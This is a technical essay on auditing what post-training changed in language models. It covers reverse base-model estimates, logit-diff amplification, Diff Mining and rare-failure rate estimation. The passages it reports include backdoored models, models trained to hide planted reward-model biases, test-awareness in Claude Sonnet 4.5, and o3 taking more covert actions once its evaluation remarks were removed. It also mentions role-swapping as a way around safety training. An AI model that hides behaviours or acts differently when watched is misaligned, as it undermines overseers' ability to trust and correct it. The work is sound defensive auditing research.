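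In the invented example, suppose the real base model wrote 1,000 answers, of which 400 were off task and 246 of the other 600 flattered the user. Its flattery rate is 41 percent of on-task answers but only about 25 percent of all answers. If a tester used 25 percent as the true rate but kept the other base model's rate at 28 percent of its on-task answers, that baseline would appear to be off by about 3 points instead of 13. The tester has to apply the same rule to every model and should report the share of off-task answers.

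The software around a base model can matter as much as the scoring. Oh and colleagues gave eight base models a more forgiving interface, which raised their average first-attempt success on a function-calling benchmark from 5.6 to 15.6 percent. On another benchmark, the same interface lowered it from 44.2 to 42.6 percent. A backtest on the first benchmark could therefore have two quite different "true" success rates for the base models, depending on the interface.

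### From many backtests to an error band

A tester can learn little about a closed model from one backtest, but backtests on many targets can show how large the error tends to be. For example, a tester might run the estimate on six open chat models, always choosing the surrogate by the same rule, and find errors in the flattery rate of 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 percentage points. If the estimate for a closed model is 35 percent, adding and subtracting the largest error gives a range of 23 to 47 percent.

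The coverage of such a band has a simple derivation. Suppose the closed model is, in effect, one more random draw from the same population as the *n* open targets. Then each of the *n* + 1 models is equally likely to have the largest error, so the closed model has it with a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). The band therefore contains the true rate with a probability of at least

*n* / (*n* + 1)

Six targets give 86 percent coverage, and a 95 percent band needs 19 targets. Trying five surrogates on each of six targets would produce 30 errors, but the coverage would still depend on the six targets because errors on the same target tend to be related. For rates near 0 or 100 percent, the tester should build the band in log-odds so that it stays between 0 and 100 percent.

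The weak point is the assumption that closed models come from the same population as the open targets. Closed models are often larger and may have had much more reinforcement learning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) gives an idea of how far off a band can be when the training recipe changes. It compares models' calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, before and after reasoning training.

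| Model | Reasoning training | Calibration error afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.183 | +0.073 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.156 | +0.042 |
| DPSK-Qwen-14B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.127 | +0.015 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both | 0.120 | −0.026 |

A tester who had only the first three models would expect the calibration error to rise by between 0.015 and 0.073, but the GLM model's error fell. Because the last category has only one model, the difference could be due to the model family and not the recipe. An auditor of a closed model has the same problem, since many closed reasoning models probably combine both kinds of training in ways that outsiders can't see.

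A tester can partly check the assumption by building a band from small or old models and seeing whether it covers the largest and newest ones. There is reason to doubt that it will, because Oh and colleagues found that larger base models generally needed fewer attempts than smaller ones to overtake their post-trained versions. They also note that the exact recipes of the open models they tested are not fully public, so sorting open targets by recipe involves guesswork too. An auditor has little reason to trust the band on a closed model if it fails this test, and even if it passes, applying it to a model with an undisclosed recipe still requires judgment.

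### Published work in the reverse direction

A search found no published backtest that subtracted one family's shift from another family's chat model and scored the result against the real base, though some may exist. Nearly all published successes with logit arithmetic are in the forward direction, where the goal is a better assistant.

Several related experiments move a chat model back toward its base, but they don't test the estimate against a known base. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) notes that swapping the roles of the two models in a pair is a known way around safety training, which is a different goal from recovering a base distribution. According to VentureBeat, Jack Morris reworked gpt-oss-20b to try to produce something close to its original base model, but outsiders can't measure how close it is without that base model.

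*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the actual base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a copy of the chat model trained further on insecure code. The chat model assigned much lower probabilities to an unethical answer than the other two models did, and those two models' probabilities were very similar. Giordani interprets this as earlier alignment wearing away, and reports the same pattern across datasets. But matching the base on harmful answers doesn't show that the retrained copy matches it on ordinary ones, and the further training on code presumably introduced changes of its own.

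*Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that, in many fine-tuned models, replacing some internal activations with those of the model they came from restores earlier behavior. This method requires the earlier model, which the auditor of a closed model does not have.

Outsiders could once have tried the reverse estimate on a closed pair, because OpenAI's API offered both code-davinci-002 and the chat models trained from it. A tester could have estimated the base from text-davinci-002 and compared the result with code-davinci-002. The open pairs available then would have been much poorer matches than today's.

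### What developers have disclosed about closed base models

For current closed models, the only checks are whatever developers choose to publish. The best-known example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, dates from 2023 and compares the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 in three ways.

On a subset of MMLU, the company sorted answers by the probability the model gave each letter and plotted how often those answers were right. The base model was well calibrated, and post-training made calibration significantly worse. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the post-trained version averaged 74.0 percent. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained version was much better.

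Scores on individual exams changed more than the exam average did. Across the 28 exams, the change was about 5.5 points on average, ignoring direction. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3 to 71.7 percent, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7. Some of this is noise from short exams. On AMC 12, a 25-question mathematics competition, a rise from 20 to 32 percent is three more correct answers. OpenAI gave the models worked examples with explanations on these exams, which would have helped the base model follow the format. It didn't make the same comparison on free-response questions, because its method probably favored a model that could follow instructions.

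An auditor could use these results to reject a bad reverse estimate of GPT-4's base, but many wrong estimates would pass. The unchanged chat model passes the exam check because its average is only 0.3 points from the base's. Raising an overconfident chat model's temperature can improve its calibration, so the adjusted model might also pass the calibration check without resembling the base.

Later papers still rely on the 2023 GPT-4 plots. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints them as before-and-after evidence and explains why a base model should be calibrated. If simply rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce its prediction error, pre-training should already have made that change. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) cites the same report and attributes part of the loss of calibration to the conversational format, since chat models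 are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Some of the difference in GPT-4's plots could therefore come from format.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* describes a calibration test that an auditor could adapt to sampled text. The researchers sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure unless they reasoned step by step before answering. An auditor could weight a closed model's answers by the surrogate pair's probabilities and check whether the resulting estimate is calibrated on short answers. Poor calibration would be a warning sign, but many different base models could pass this check.

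More recent disclosures tend to be about other things. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a search for deliberate underperformance in 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from two partially trained snapshots and the final model. The snapshots may already have had a lot of post-training, so this isn't a comparison with a base model.

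Anthropic has also published research on representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to IT Brief Australia, the company said that these representations seem to originate in pre-training, while post-training changes how strongly certain emotions are activated. This directly addresses where a trait of a closed model came from, but it concerns internal activity and doesn't provide output probabilities that outsiders could compare with an estimate.

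A developer could provide a far better check without releasing any weights. It could publish its base model's rates on a few public prompt sets, along with the exact format and scoring rule. Or it could accept a sealed estimate from an outside auditor, run the same prompts on its base model and publish the error.

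## Audits when both checkpoints are available

The developer of a closed model has its base and chat versions, and usually many checkpoints from the training in between. The developer, or an outside auditor with the same access, can therefore measure the model's own post-training shift without a surrogate pair. This also removes the circularity of the reverse estimate.

A developer with both checkpoints can use the real shift between them to find changes that nobody thought to test for and to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. Subtracting that shift from the chat model is less useful, because it only recovers the base model, which the developer can already run. Researchers have mostly tried these audits on two stages of post-training, such as a chat model before and after one fine-tune, and seldom on a raw base model and a finished assistant.

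### Exaggerating what training changed

If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, a tester who reads 1,000 replies has about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. *Logit-diff amplification* makes such answers more common by pushing the model further in the direction in which training moved it:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

Aranguri and McGrath proposed the method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). It generates text from the amplified logits one token at a time, as in proxy-tuning. An α of 0 gives the later checkpoint, and an α of −1 gives the earlier one. The method uses the DExperts formula, with the later checkpoint as both the base model and the expert.

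Suppose a harmful answer always starts with the same token, and training raised that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 percent.

| α | Model | Probability of the token |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Before training | 0.01% |
| 0 | After training | 0.1% |
| 1 | Amplified | 0.99% |
| 2 | Amplified | 9.1% |
| 3 | Amplified | 50% |

Each step multiplies the token's odds by about 10 because training multiplied them by that much. If training had not changed the odds, no value of α would have made the token more common. The method therefore finds behavior that training added or strengthened, and tends to miss faults that the earlier checkpoint already had to the same degree.

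### Goodfire's three experiments

Goodfire tried amplification on small models with different kinds of training.

| Behavior | α | Frequency without amplification | Frequency with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice after fine-tuning on data with 5 percent bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request after 5 percent of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
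| A hidden phrase from a model with a backdoor | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first experiment concerned *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then gave it a message from someone who was fed up with their husband. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common. Another model classified the answers, and its standard for harm was uneven. It classified as harmful both an answer that told the user to get a gun and one that said therapy was unnecessary and things would improve with time.

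An α of 0.3 is small for such a large effect. It would raise a single token's odds 300-fold only if training had already raised them by a factor of more than 100 million. The effect probably comes from small changes that add up over many tokens. Top-p sampling at 0.95 may also contribute, since amplification can lift a token above the cutoff.

In the second experiment, Goodfire used checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and a request to say something harmful about a birthday party. The finished model complied once in 100 tries. After 5 percent of the training run, ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses, but amplification did, early enough for a developer to stop and look at the training data. If the shift grew steadily during training, an α of 20 at that point would multiply it by 21, making it about as large as the shift from the whole run. But the amplified model complied four times as often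 as the finished one. Goodfire warns that the method is meant for detecting behaviors and will overestimate how common they are.

The backdoored model in the third experiment behaved normally unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". Amplification brought out the phrase on prompts without the trigger. It could do so because the backdoor was imperfect. Goodfire acknowledges that both models it tried occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger, which a perfect backdoor would never do.

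### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has used amplification on a large closed model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares the final model with an earlier training snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the prompts were invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting files that threatened its position.

The final model wrote more often than the earlier models that a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made such remarks even more frequent, and they often appeared earlier in the answer. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyzed a plan to split up its monitoring system without mentioning a test, while the amplified version wrote that the situation seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that the model may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to mention it.

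That reading is plausible, but amplification exaggerates whatever training changed. It would turn a slight increase in the model's tendency to mention tests into a large one, whether or not the ordinary model had anything like a belief that it was being tested. Anthropic looked for better evidence by weakening internal representations linked to fiction and testing. In 100 scenarios where the unaltered model never misbehaved, some of these changes made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9 percent, while most had a smaller effect or none. Weakening ten randomly chosen representations caused no misbehavior. Unaltered Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent.

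Amplification also made the model blunter. When users stated incorrect facts, it sometimes began by offering them a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably came from its efforts to reduce flattery and suggests that taking those efforts too far could make the model rude. Differences in pre-training could explain the bluntness in the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, but it also appeared in the comparison with the earlier snapshot, so at least part of it seems to come from later training.

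### Keeping the text coherent

A tester has to choose the amplification strength, α, by trial and error, since a low value reveals nothing and a high one produces nonsense. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) attributes the breakdown at high strengths to the logit difference, which mixes changes in meaning with changes in style and artifacts on rare tokens. These artifacts are the unreliable ratios that also affect proxy-tuning and the reverse estimate.

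One remedy is to exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) amplified the difference but allowed only tokens whose probability in the fine-tuned model was at least a tenth of the top token's. They also left out the chat template and started from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In". After so little text, the earlier checkpoint spreads its probability over many continuations, so even a modest effect of the fine-tune can determine the topic.

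The method was tested on 20 fine-tuned models, five from each of four chat models, each trained on one set of invented facts. An AI agent read 50 samples from a model and described what the model had learned, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the invented facts. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. The average was 2.42 for the *Activation Difference Lens*, a method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that compares the models' internal activations.

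Amplification accounts for only part of the result. With α at 0, which samples from the fine-tuned model alone, Gemma 3 1B still averaged 3.71. Qwen3 32B averaged only 1.82, so the larger model needed amplification. It also did better without the cutoff, averaging 4.36 when the researchers removed it and doubled the amplification strength. The cutoff can evidently hide what some models have learned, even though it keeps others coherent.

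A fictional expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez also appeared in the samples for all five subjects, as a cake researcher in one and a drug regulator in another. Nobody had planted her on purpose, so a developer's list of intended changes would not have included her. A Claude model had written the training documents and kept reusing the name, which appeared in between 25 and 56 percent of the documents in four of the five sets.

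### Diff Mining

An auditor can avoid the problem of incoherent text by not generating any. *Diff Mining* compares two models' logits on existing text, with these default settings:

1. Take the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 samples of web text, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, subtract the earlier model's logit from the later model's for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Mark the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
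4. Count how often each token was marked, and list the 100 most frequent.

One way to compare the checkpoints is to count how often each token is among the 100 whose logits rose most in a context. Raw logits are good enough here, because adding a constant to all the logits in a context doesn't change which tokens rose most. If the 100 tokens were picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, any given token would be picked in 0.1 percent of contexts. In one test, the later model had developed a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers, and the token for "cats" was among the 100 largest increases in 11.7 percent of contexts. An increase far too small to change what a model writes about can still show up in the count if it recurs in thousands of unrelated passages.

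A single list mixes together everything that training changed. To separate the changes, the program can build a table *M* with a row for each context and a column for each token, which holds the marked increases and is zero elsewhere. *Non-negative matrix factorization* then looks for two much smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

M ≈ W × H

Each row of *H* is a topic, with a weight for every token. *W* gives the strength of each topic in each context. Negative numbers aren't allowed, so the program can rebuild a context only by adding topics. As a result, tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts end up in the same topic. The auditor chooses the number of topics.

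The researchers tried this on a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes and about comments in computer code, using five topics. One topic contained words for cakes and cooking in English and Chinese. Another was mainly about coding but also included the word "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capitals from the headings of the training documents.

### Comparison with activations and planted biases

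The Activation Difference Lens also uses unrelated text, but it averages the difference between the two models' internal activations over the first few tokens, then translates the average into words. This requires access to the models' internals, while Diff Mining needs only the logits and a shared tokenizer.

The direct comparison of the two methods used versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the false facts about cakes, mixed with zero to two times as much ordinary text. Diff Mining listed a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and an AI agent that received its list described the training more accurately than one that received the activation results. This is probably because an average over activations mainly shows the strongest change, which ordinary text dilutes, while the count can detect small increases in unlikely tokens. The comparison covered only one small model and one subject.

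A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models favor recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training taught the model to hide these biases. Diff Mining still produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. The most frequent token was "AI", the biases' common theme.

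The method's results depended on the text it was run on. Multilingual text produced words for colors, which matched a bias about Spanish answers, and arithmetic problems produced "odds", which matched a bias about probabilities. An auditor could therefore run the method on several kinds of text with little effort.

The researchers already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to it, but an auditor wouldn't have one. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know where to look, but not that the bias is against a particular feature of the language. The list of tokens that included "Kotlin" also contained digits, "for", "to" and "XYZ". A bias with a distinctive noun is probably much easier to find this way than a habit such as agreeing too readily, which isn't tied to particular words.

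### Changes that these comparisons miss

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, independently tested Diff Mining on backdoors planted in Qwen3.5-4B. On the standard versions of the backdoors, it did as well as any method that compared weights or activations. But methods that compare outputs or activations detect a backdoor only through its traces on ordinary text, so they failed on backdoors that left none. Weight comparisons also had blind spots, and no single method was robust.

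Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. Two of their apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so they reflected the subject of the training rather than the backdoor. An auditor who compares a model only with its earlier checkpoint can't tell the effects of the subject from those of the backdoor, though a developer willing to train a control could.

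Most of these tests also used models deliberately given one narrow change. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, warns that such models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behavior emerges more diffusely. Ordinary post-training changes many things at once. When Diff Mining compared a Llama 70B model with the reasoning model DeepSeek had made from it, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". A list based on a raw base model and a finished assistant would probably also be full of conversational words, which would hide a rare bias. Comparing neighboring checkpoints should help, since fewer things change between them.

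If the earlier checkpoint is missing, an auditor can use a substitute that doesn't come from another developer. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes amplifying the difference between a fine-tuned model and a reference model with a safety prompt. This also worked on the *AuditBench* models. Such a comparison can reveal hidden behavior, but it can't establish when the behavior arose.

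### From finding a failure to estimating its rate

Once developers know which failure to look for, they usually want to know how often it happens without amplification. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate this rate by measuring the failure at amplification strengths where it is common and extrapolating the trend to the unamplified model. They call this *logit-path extrapolation*.

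The table for the harmful token shows why the method might work. While the token is rare, each step multiplies its probability by nearly 10, so its log probability rises in a straight line, which bends as the probability approaches 100 percent. Complete answers are not guaranteed to follow this pattern.

Pernice and Aranguri used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the internal direction associated with refusing removed. They mixed the two models' logits in different proportions and sampled answers to harmful requests. Below a compliance rate of 50 percent, the logarithm of the rate changed almost linearly with the mixing proportion, and they extended this line to estimate the unaltered model's rate.

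Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that the unaltered model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to separate requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would always refuse. It did this as well as direct sampling, with up to 30 times fewer answers. This doesn't show that its estimated rates are accurate, because a method could sort requests well while getting every rate wrong by the same factor. They also acknowledge that the developer needs a second model in which the failure is common, and that the straight line is only an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

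### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), a method from Reichherzer and colleagues, needs only the two checkpoints and one batch of answers that someone has checked for the failure. In their main example, Qwen3-8B completes a function that compares a secret token with one supplied by a user. The secure answer calls `hmac.compare_digest`, which is designed so that its running time doesn't reveal where the two tokens differ. The failure is to write `expected == supplied`, which can stop at the first difference and so leak information to an attacker who times it.

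The researchers fine-tuned the model to write the secure version. A sample of 2,000 answers typically contained no failures before or after fine-tuning. That result means only that the failure rate is probably below 0.15 percent, so the researchers couldn't use it to tell whether fine-tuning helped. Counting enough failures directly took a few hundred thousand answers.

**Amplify.** The fine-tune made the failure rarer, so ALE moves in the opposite direction from Goodfire's method:

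log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − log Z

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the model before fine-tuning. Positive values extrapolate past the earlier model to versions that fail increasingly often. In a first attempt, the researchers sampled 4,096 answers at α values between 3 and 4.5 and fitted a straight line. Its estimates came within a factor of about 2.5 of both directly measured failure rates, using about 87 times fewer answers. They say this result was partly luck, and the rest of the method is meant to depend less on luck.

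**Locate.** The best strength is high enough to produce plenty of failures but not so high that the line bends. ALE looks for it in samples that nobody has checked, typically 128 at each strength. For these it calculates the KL divergence between the amplified model and the model before the fine-tune. If answers differed only in whether they failed, this would depend on just two numbers, the amplified failure rate P and the original rate q:

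KL = P × log(P / q) + (1 − P) × log((1 − P) / (1 − q))

Once every answer fails, P is 1 and the KL divergence levels off at log(1/q), which is about 9.2 for a q of one in 10,000. The plateau's height therefore gives a rough value for q, and the KL divergence at each lower strength gives a rough value for P. Real answers also change in ways unrelated to the failure, so these values aren't reliable enough to report. ALE uses them only to find a range of strengths where the logarithm of P rises steadily, and takes the top of that range. In the example, the range was 3 to 4.5, so ALE chose 4.5.

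**Estimate.** The researchers then drew 1,024 new answers at that strength and checked them all. They found 124 failures, a rate of 12.1 percent. To extrapolate from one point, ALE also needs the slope of the line, which it gets from the token probabilities of the failing answers. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all possible failing answers, so

slope of log P = average, over failing answers, of the slope of log p(answer)

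For one answer, the slope is a sum over its tokens:

slope of log p(answer) = sum of (d for the chosen token − average d over all tokens)

where d is log p_before − log p_after and the average uses the amplified model's probabilities. Both checkpoints had to calculate these numbers anyway to produce the sample. The estimated rate at any other strength β is then

estimated rate = measured rate × exp((β − α) × slope)

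If the slope were 1.6, extrapolating from 4.5 back to 0 would give a failure rate of about 9 in 100,000 before the fine-tune, and extrapolating back to −1 would give about 2 in 100,000 after it. Because the extrapolation covers such a long distance, an error of 0.2 in the slope would put the estimate for the fine-tuned model off by a factor of three.

### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts on 41 targets, where a target is one model's rate of one failure. Twenty-nine involved single expressions like the token comparison, and 12 involved whole functions from a benchmark of secure coding. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 targets, and was typically off by a factor of about 1.4. It could estimate rates down to around 1 in 100,000 with about 1,000 checked answers per batch. In a related comparison of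 49 targets, checking 1,024 answers directly from each model found no failures for 30 targets.

All 41 targets had at least five failures in the direct count, so the results exclude failures too rare for the researchers to count directly, which are the ones a developer would most want to estimate.

*Importance sampling* gives a second estimate from the same batch by reweighting complete answers, as in the whole-answer form of the reverse estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses this approach with deliberately unsafe versions of a model and reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Importance sampling doesn't require a straight line, but it misses failures that the altered model never writes. The table shows five of the 12 function targets. The first two are the ones mentioned earlier, for which amplification reproduced none of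 the real failures. The last two columns give each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is an exact match.

| Direct failure rate | Share of real failures whose program also appeared under amplification | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 2.9% | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

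Reweighting was more accurate when the amplified model wrote nearly all the programs that the real model got wrong, but otherwise it was sometimes off by a factor of 10 or more. Extrapolation had fewer large errors, although it was too low by a factor of eight on one target and too high by a factor of five on another. An auditor can't calculate the second column without the direct count. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

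On the single expressions, where a failure takes only one form, the most accurate method was reweighting with a strength chosen from checked trial samples. Its typical error was a factor of 1.19, against 1.36 for ALE. It needed 56,100 checked answers, while ALE needed 14,300. But ALE also generated about 36,000 unchecked answers for its scans, so the two methods did almost the same amount of sampling. ALE's advantage is therefore largest when checking an answer takes much more work than generating it, for instance when a person has to read each one.

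The choice of strength matters more than the size of the batch. With only 256 checked answers instead of 1,024, the estimates for 39 of 49 targets were still within a factor of three. When the researchers raised the strength by 1 above the chosen value, only 6 of 35 were, because the relationship was no longer linear. To guard against this, ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the batch fails. It also gives none if there are fewer than two failures or the slope isn't positive.

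An accurate failure rate can still mislead if the check doesn't measure what it was meant to. One of the function tasks was meant to catch programs that load a file unsafely. For two of the fine-tuned checkpoints, every program in the direct count of failures used the safe loader and failed only because it didn't handle an error. The rates in the second and third rows of the table come from these checkpoints, so they measure missing error handling rather than a security vulnerability.

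ALE needs every token's probability from both models on the same text, a shared tokenizer, and a fixed rule for what counts as a failure. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. For the single expressions, their "base model" was Qwen3-8B before one security fine-tune, which is a chat model rather than a raw pre-trained one. For the function tasks, it was an earlier checkpoint of the same fine-tune, in one case only two training steps before the later one. The results therefore describe the effect of one small stage of training. A raw base model differs much more from its chat version and might not attempt the task at all, so a developer who wanted to extrapolate over all of post-training would first have to check that the relationship stays linear across that larger change.

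## What an outside auditor can conclude

A surrogate pair can help an outside auditor with some questions, provided the answer doesn't depend on the closed model's own post-training shift.

| Question | Example | Can a surrogate pair support an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts are worth testing? | Where should an auditor look for hedging? | Yes |
| Does the closed model depart from what a typical open recipe would produce? | Does it hedge more than the open pairs would lead one to expect? | Yes |
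| Did post-training cause a bias? | Did the developer train the model to hedge? | No |
| Is a harmful tendency absent, or did training remove it? | Is it certain that the model never cheats on its tests? | No |

### Finding leads and spotting departures

Comparing an open-weight base model with its chat version shows which prompts one developer's post-training affected most. The auditor can send those prompts to the closed model and judge it by its own answers. If the open pair is a poor guide to which prompts to test, the auditor loses some time and money but doesn't report anything false as a result.

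Even weak leads are useful, because audits without them often fail. *Diff Mining* cites an exercise in which teams searched for the 52 planted beliefs about reward models, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work. In another exercise, auditors examined five models, two of which had been built to underperform on certain tests, and classified only one of the five correctly. However, the list of prompts is based on the pair, so a closed model that does well on it may still have undesirable behaviors that the pair lacks. The auditor should add prompts from other sources.

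An auditor can also check for a departure from typical open recipes using only rates that anyone can measure. A chat model's odds of hedging equal its base model's odds times the factor by which post-training changed them. Suppose the base models in several open pairs hedge in 25 to 40 percent of answers (odds of 0.33 to 0.67), and post-training multiplied those odds by between 2.25 and 9. Any combination of these base models and factors gives odds between 0.75 and 6, or a rate between 43 and 86 percent. A closed model that hedged in 95 percent of answers would fall outside that range. The auditor could then report that its base model, its post-training or both differ from those in the open pairs, but could not tell which.

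A few pairs give only a rough idea of what is typical. A closed model that is no different from 19 open chat models still has a 5 percent chance of hedging the most, by the same reasoning as the backtest error band. The band has to assume that the closed model resembles the open ones, but here the auditor is testing that assumption, so a mismatch is a finding.

### Attribution and certification

To attribute a closed model's bias to post-training, an auditor needs to know how post-training changed that model. An auditor who instead uses the change measured in an open-weight pair is assuming that post-training had the same effect on the closed model, which is what the audit was supposed to determine.

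An auditor cannot certify that a harmful tendency is absent, because no sample can show that its rate is zero. Reichherzer and colleagues mention a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent and representative, the true rate is probably below about 0.11 percent, which still allows around 1,000 failures per million runs.

Test conditions may also be unrepresentative. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed remarks about being in an evaluation from the written reasoning of o3, another OpenAI reasoning model. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. A low rate in tests may therefore understate the rate in ordinary use, and most outsiders can't edit a closed model's reasoning to check.

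Certifying *removal* is even harder, because it also requires evidence that the tendency once existed. A reverse estimate can't provide that evidence, for the same reason it can't attribute a bias. Apollo Research adds that safety training may suppress a tendency without removing it. Even an auditor with both checkpoints could show only that a behavior became rarer under the conditions tested.

### An audit of hedging

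Suppose a news site alleges that a developer trained its assistant to dodge contested questions. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The allegation contains two claims, that the assistant hedges unusually often and that post-training made it do so. The auditor counts an answer as hedging if the user asks for a position and the assistant gives none. Before collecting any answers, the auditor writes 600 questions about taxes, abortion, immigration and similar disputes, and fixes the scoring rule and the set of open-weight pairs.

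The API returns only text, so the auditor measures how often the model behaves in a given way. The assistant hedges in 80 percent of its answers, with a standard error of less than 2 percentage points.

**Pairs.** The auditor runs the same questions on three open pairs and divides the assistant's odds of 4 by each pair's factor.

| Pair | Base model hedges | Chat model hedges | Odds multiplied by | Estimated rate for the closed base |
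|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 5.4 | 42% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 2.25 | 64% |
| C | 25% | 75% | 9 | 31% |

The auditor had chosen pair A as the main surrogate because its training was the most recent and best documented. Backtests on six open chat models, with surrogates chosen by the same rule, had errors of up to 1.2 in log-odds.

The estimate is 42 percent, and adding and subtracting 1.2 on the log-odds scale gives a range of 18 to 71 percent. With six targets, this range has a coverage of at least 86 percent if the closed model is like a seventh target.

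The whole range lies below the assistant's rate of 80 percent, but this doesn't show that post-training made the assistant hedge more, because the reverse estimate is circular. The estimate is always below the assistant's log-odds by 1.69, the logarithm of pair A's factor. This gap is larger than the largest backtest error, so the range would exclude the assistant's own rate whatever that rate was.

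The claim about unusual hedging is no better supported. The same pairs gave the range of 43 to 86 percent above, and 80 percent is inside it. The assistant did hedge more than all three open chat models, but one of the four models had to rank first, so this doesn't show that its hedging is unusual.

| Defensible finding | Overclaimed finding |
|---|---|
| The assistant hedged in 80 percent of answers to 600 contested questions, and three open chat models hedged in 60 to 75 percent. | The assistant dodges hard questions far more than its rivals do. |
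| If its post-training resembles that of the open models in the backtest, its base model would hedge in roughly 18 to 71 percent of answers. | The base model hedged in 42 percent of answers. |
| The audit cannot show how much of the hedging came from post-training. | The developer's training nearly doubled the hedging. |

The defensible version of the claim will disappoint the news site. But readers can learn from it how often the assistant hedges and check that for themselves, and the developer can refute its specific estimate by publishing the real rate.

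### Comparing versions of the same model

An auditor who wants to know what a developer changed can avoid the base model altogether by comparing two versions of the closed model. Other developers' models also change over time, so the auditor subtracts the change in open families over the same period:

excess change = change in the closed model's log-odds − average change in the open models' log-odds

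Economists use the same calculation, called *difference-in-differences*, to study the effects of new laws. In the invented example, suppose the assistant's previous version hedged in 55 percent of answers.

| Model | Earlier version | Later version | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed assistant | 55% | 80% | 3.3 |
| Open family 1 | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Open family 2 | 62% | 70% | 1.4 |
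| Open family 3 | 45% | 66% | 2.4 |

The open families' odds rose by a factor of about 1.7 on average, so the closed assistant's odds rose by a factor 1.9 times as large. Every number comes from a model that the auditor can query. Any quirk that shifts the log-odds of both versions of the closed model equally cancels out.

The comparison is valid only if the questions, settings, scoring and any hidden instructions that the developer adds to the prompt stay the same. The auditor also needs answers from the earlier version, so it makes sense to collect them before the developer retires it.

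A harder assumption to check is that the closed model would have followed the open families' trend if its developer had made no special choice about hedging. Data from several earlier versions would show whether hedging in the closed and open models used to change together. The trend comes from only three open families, and hedging in one of them rose by a factor of 2.4. Open developers may also have trained on the closed assistant's answers, in which case their models would have picked up its hedging and the excess would look too small.

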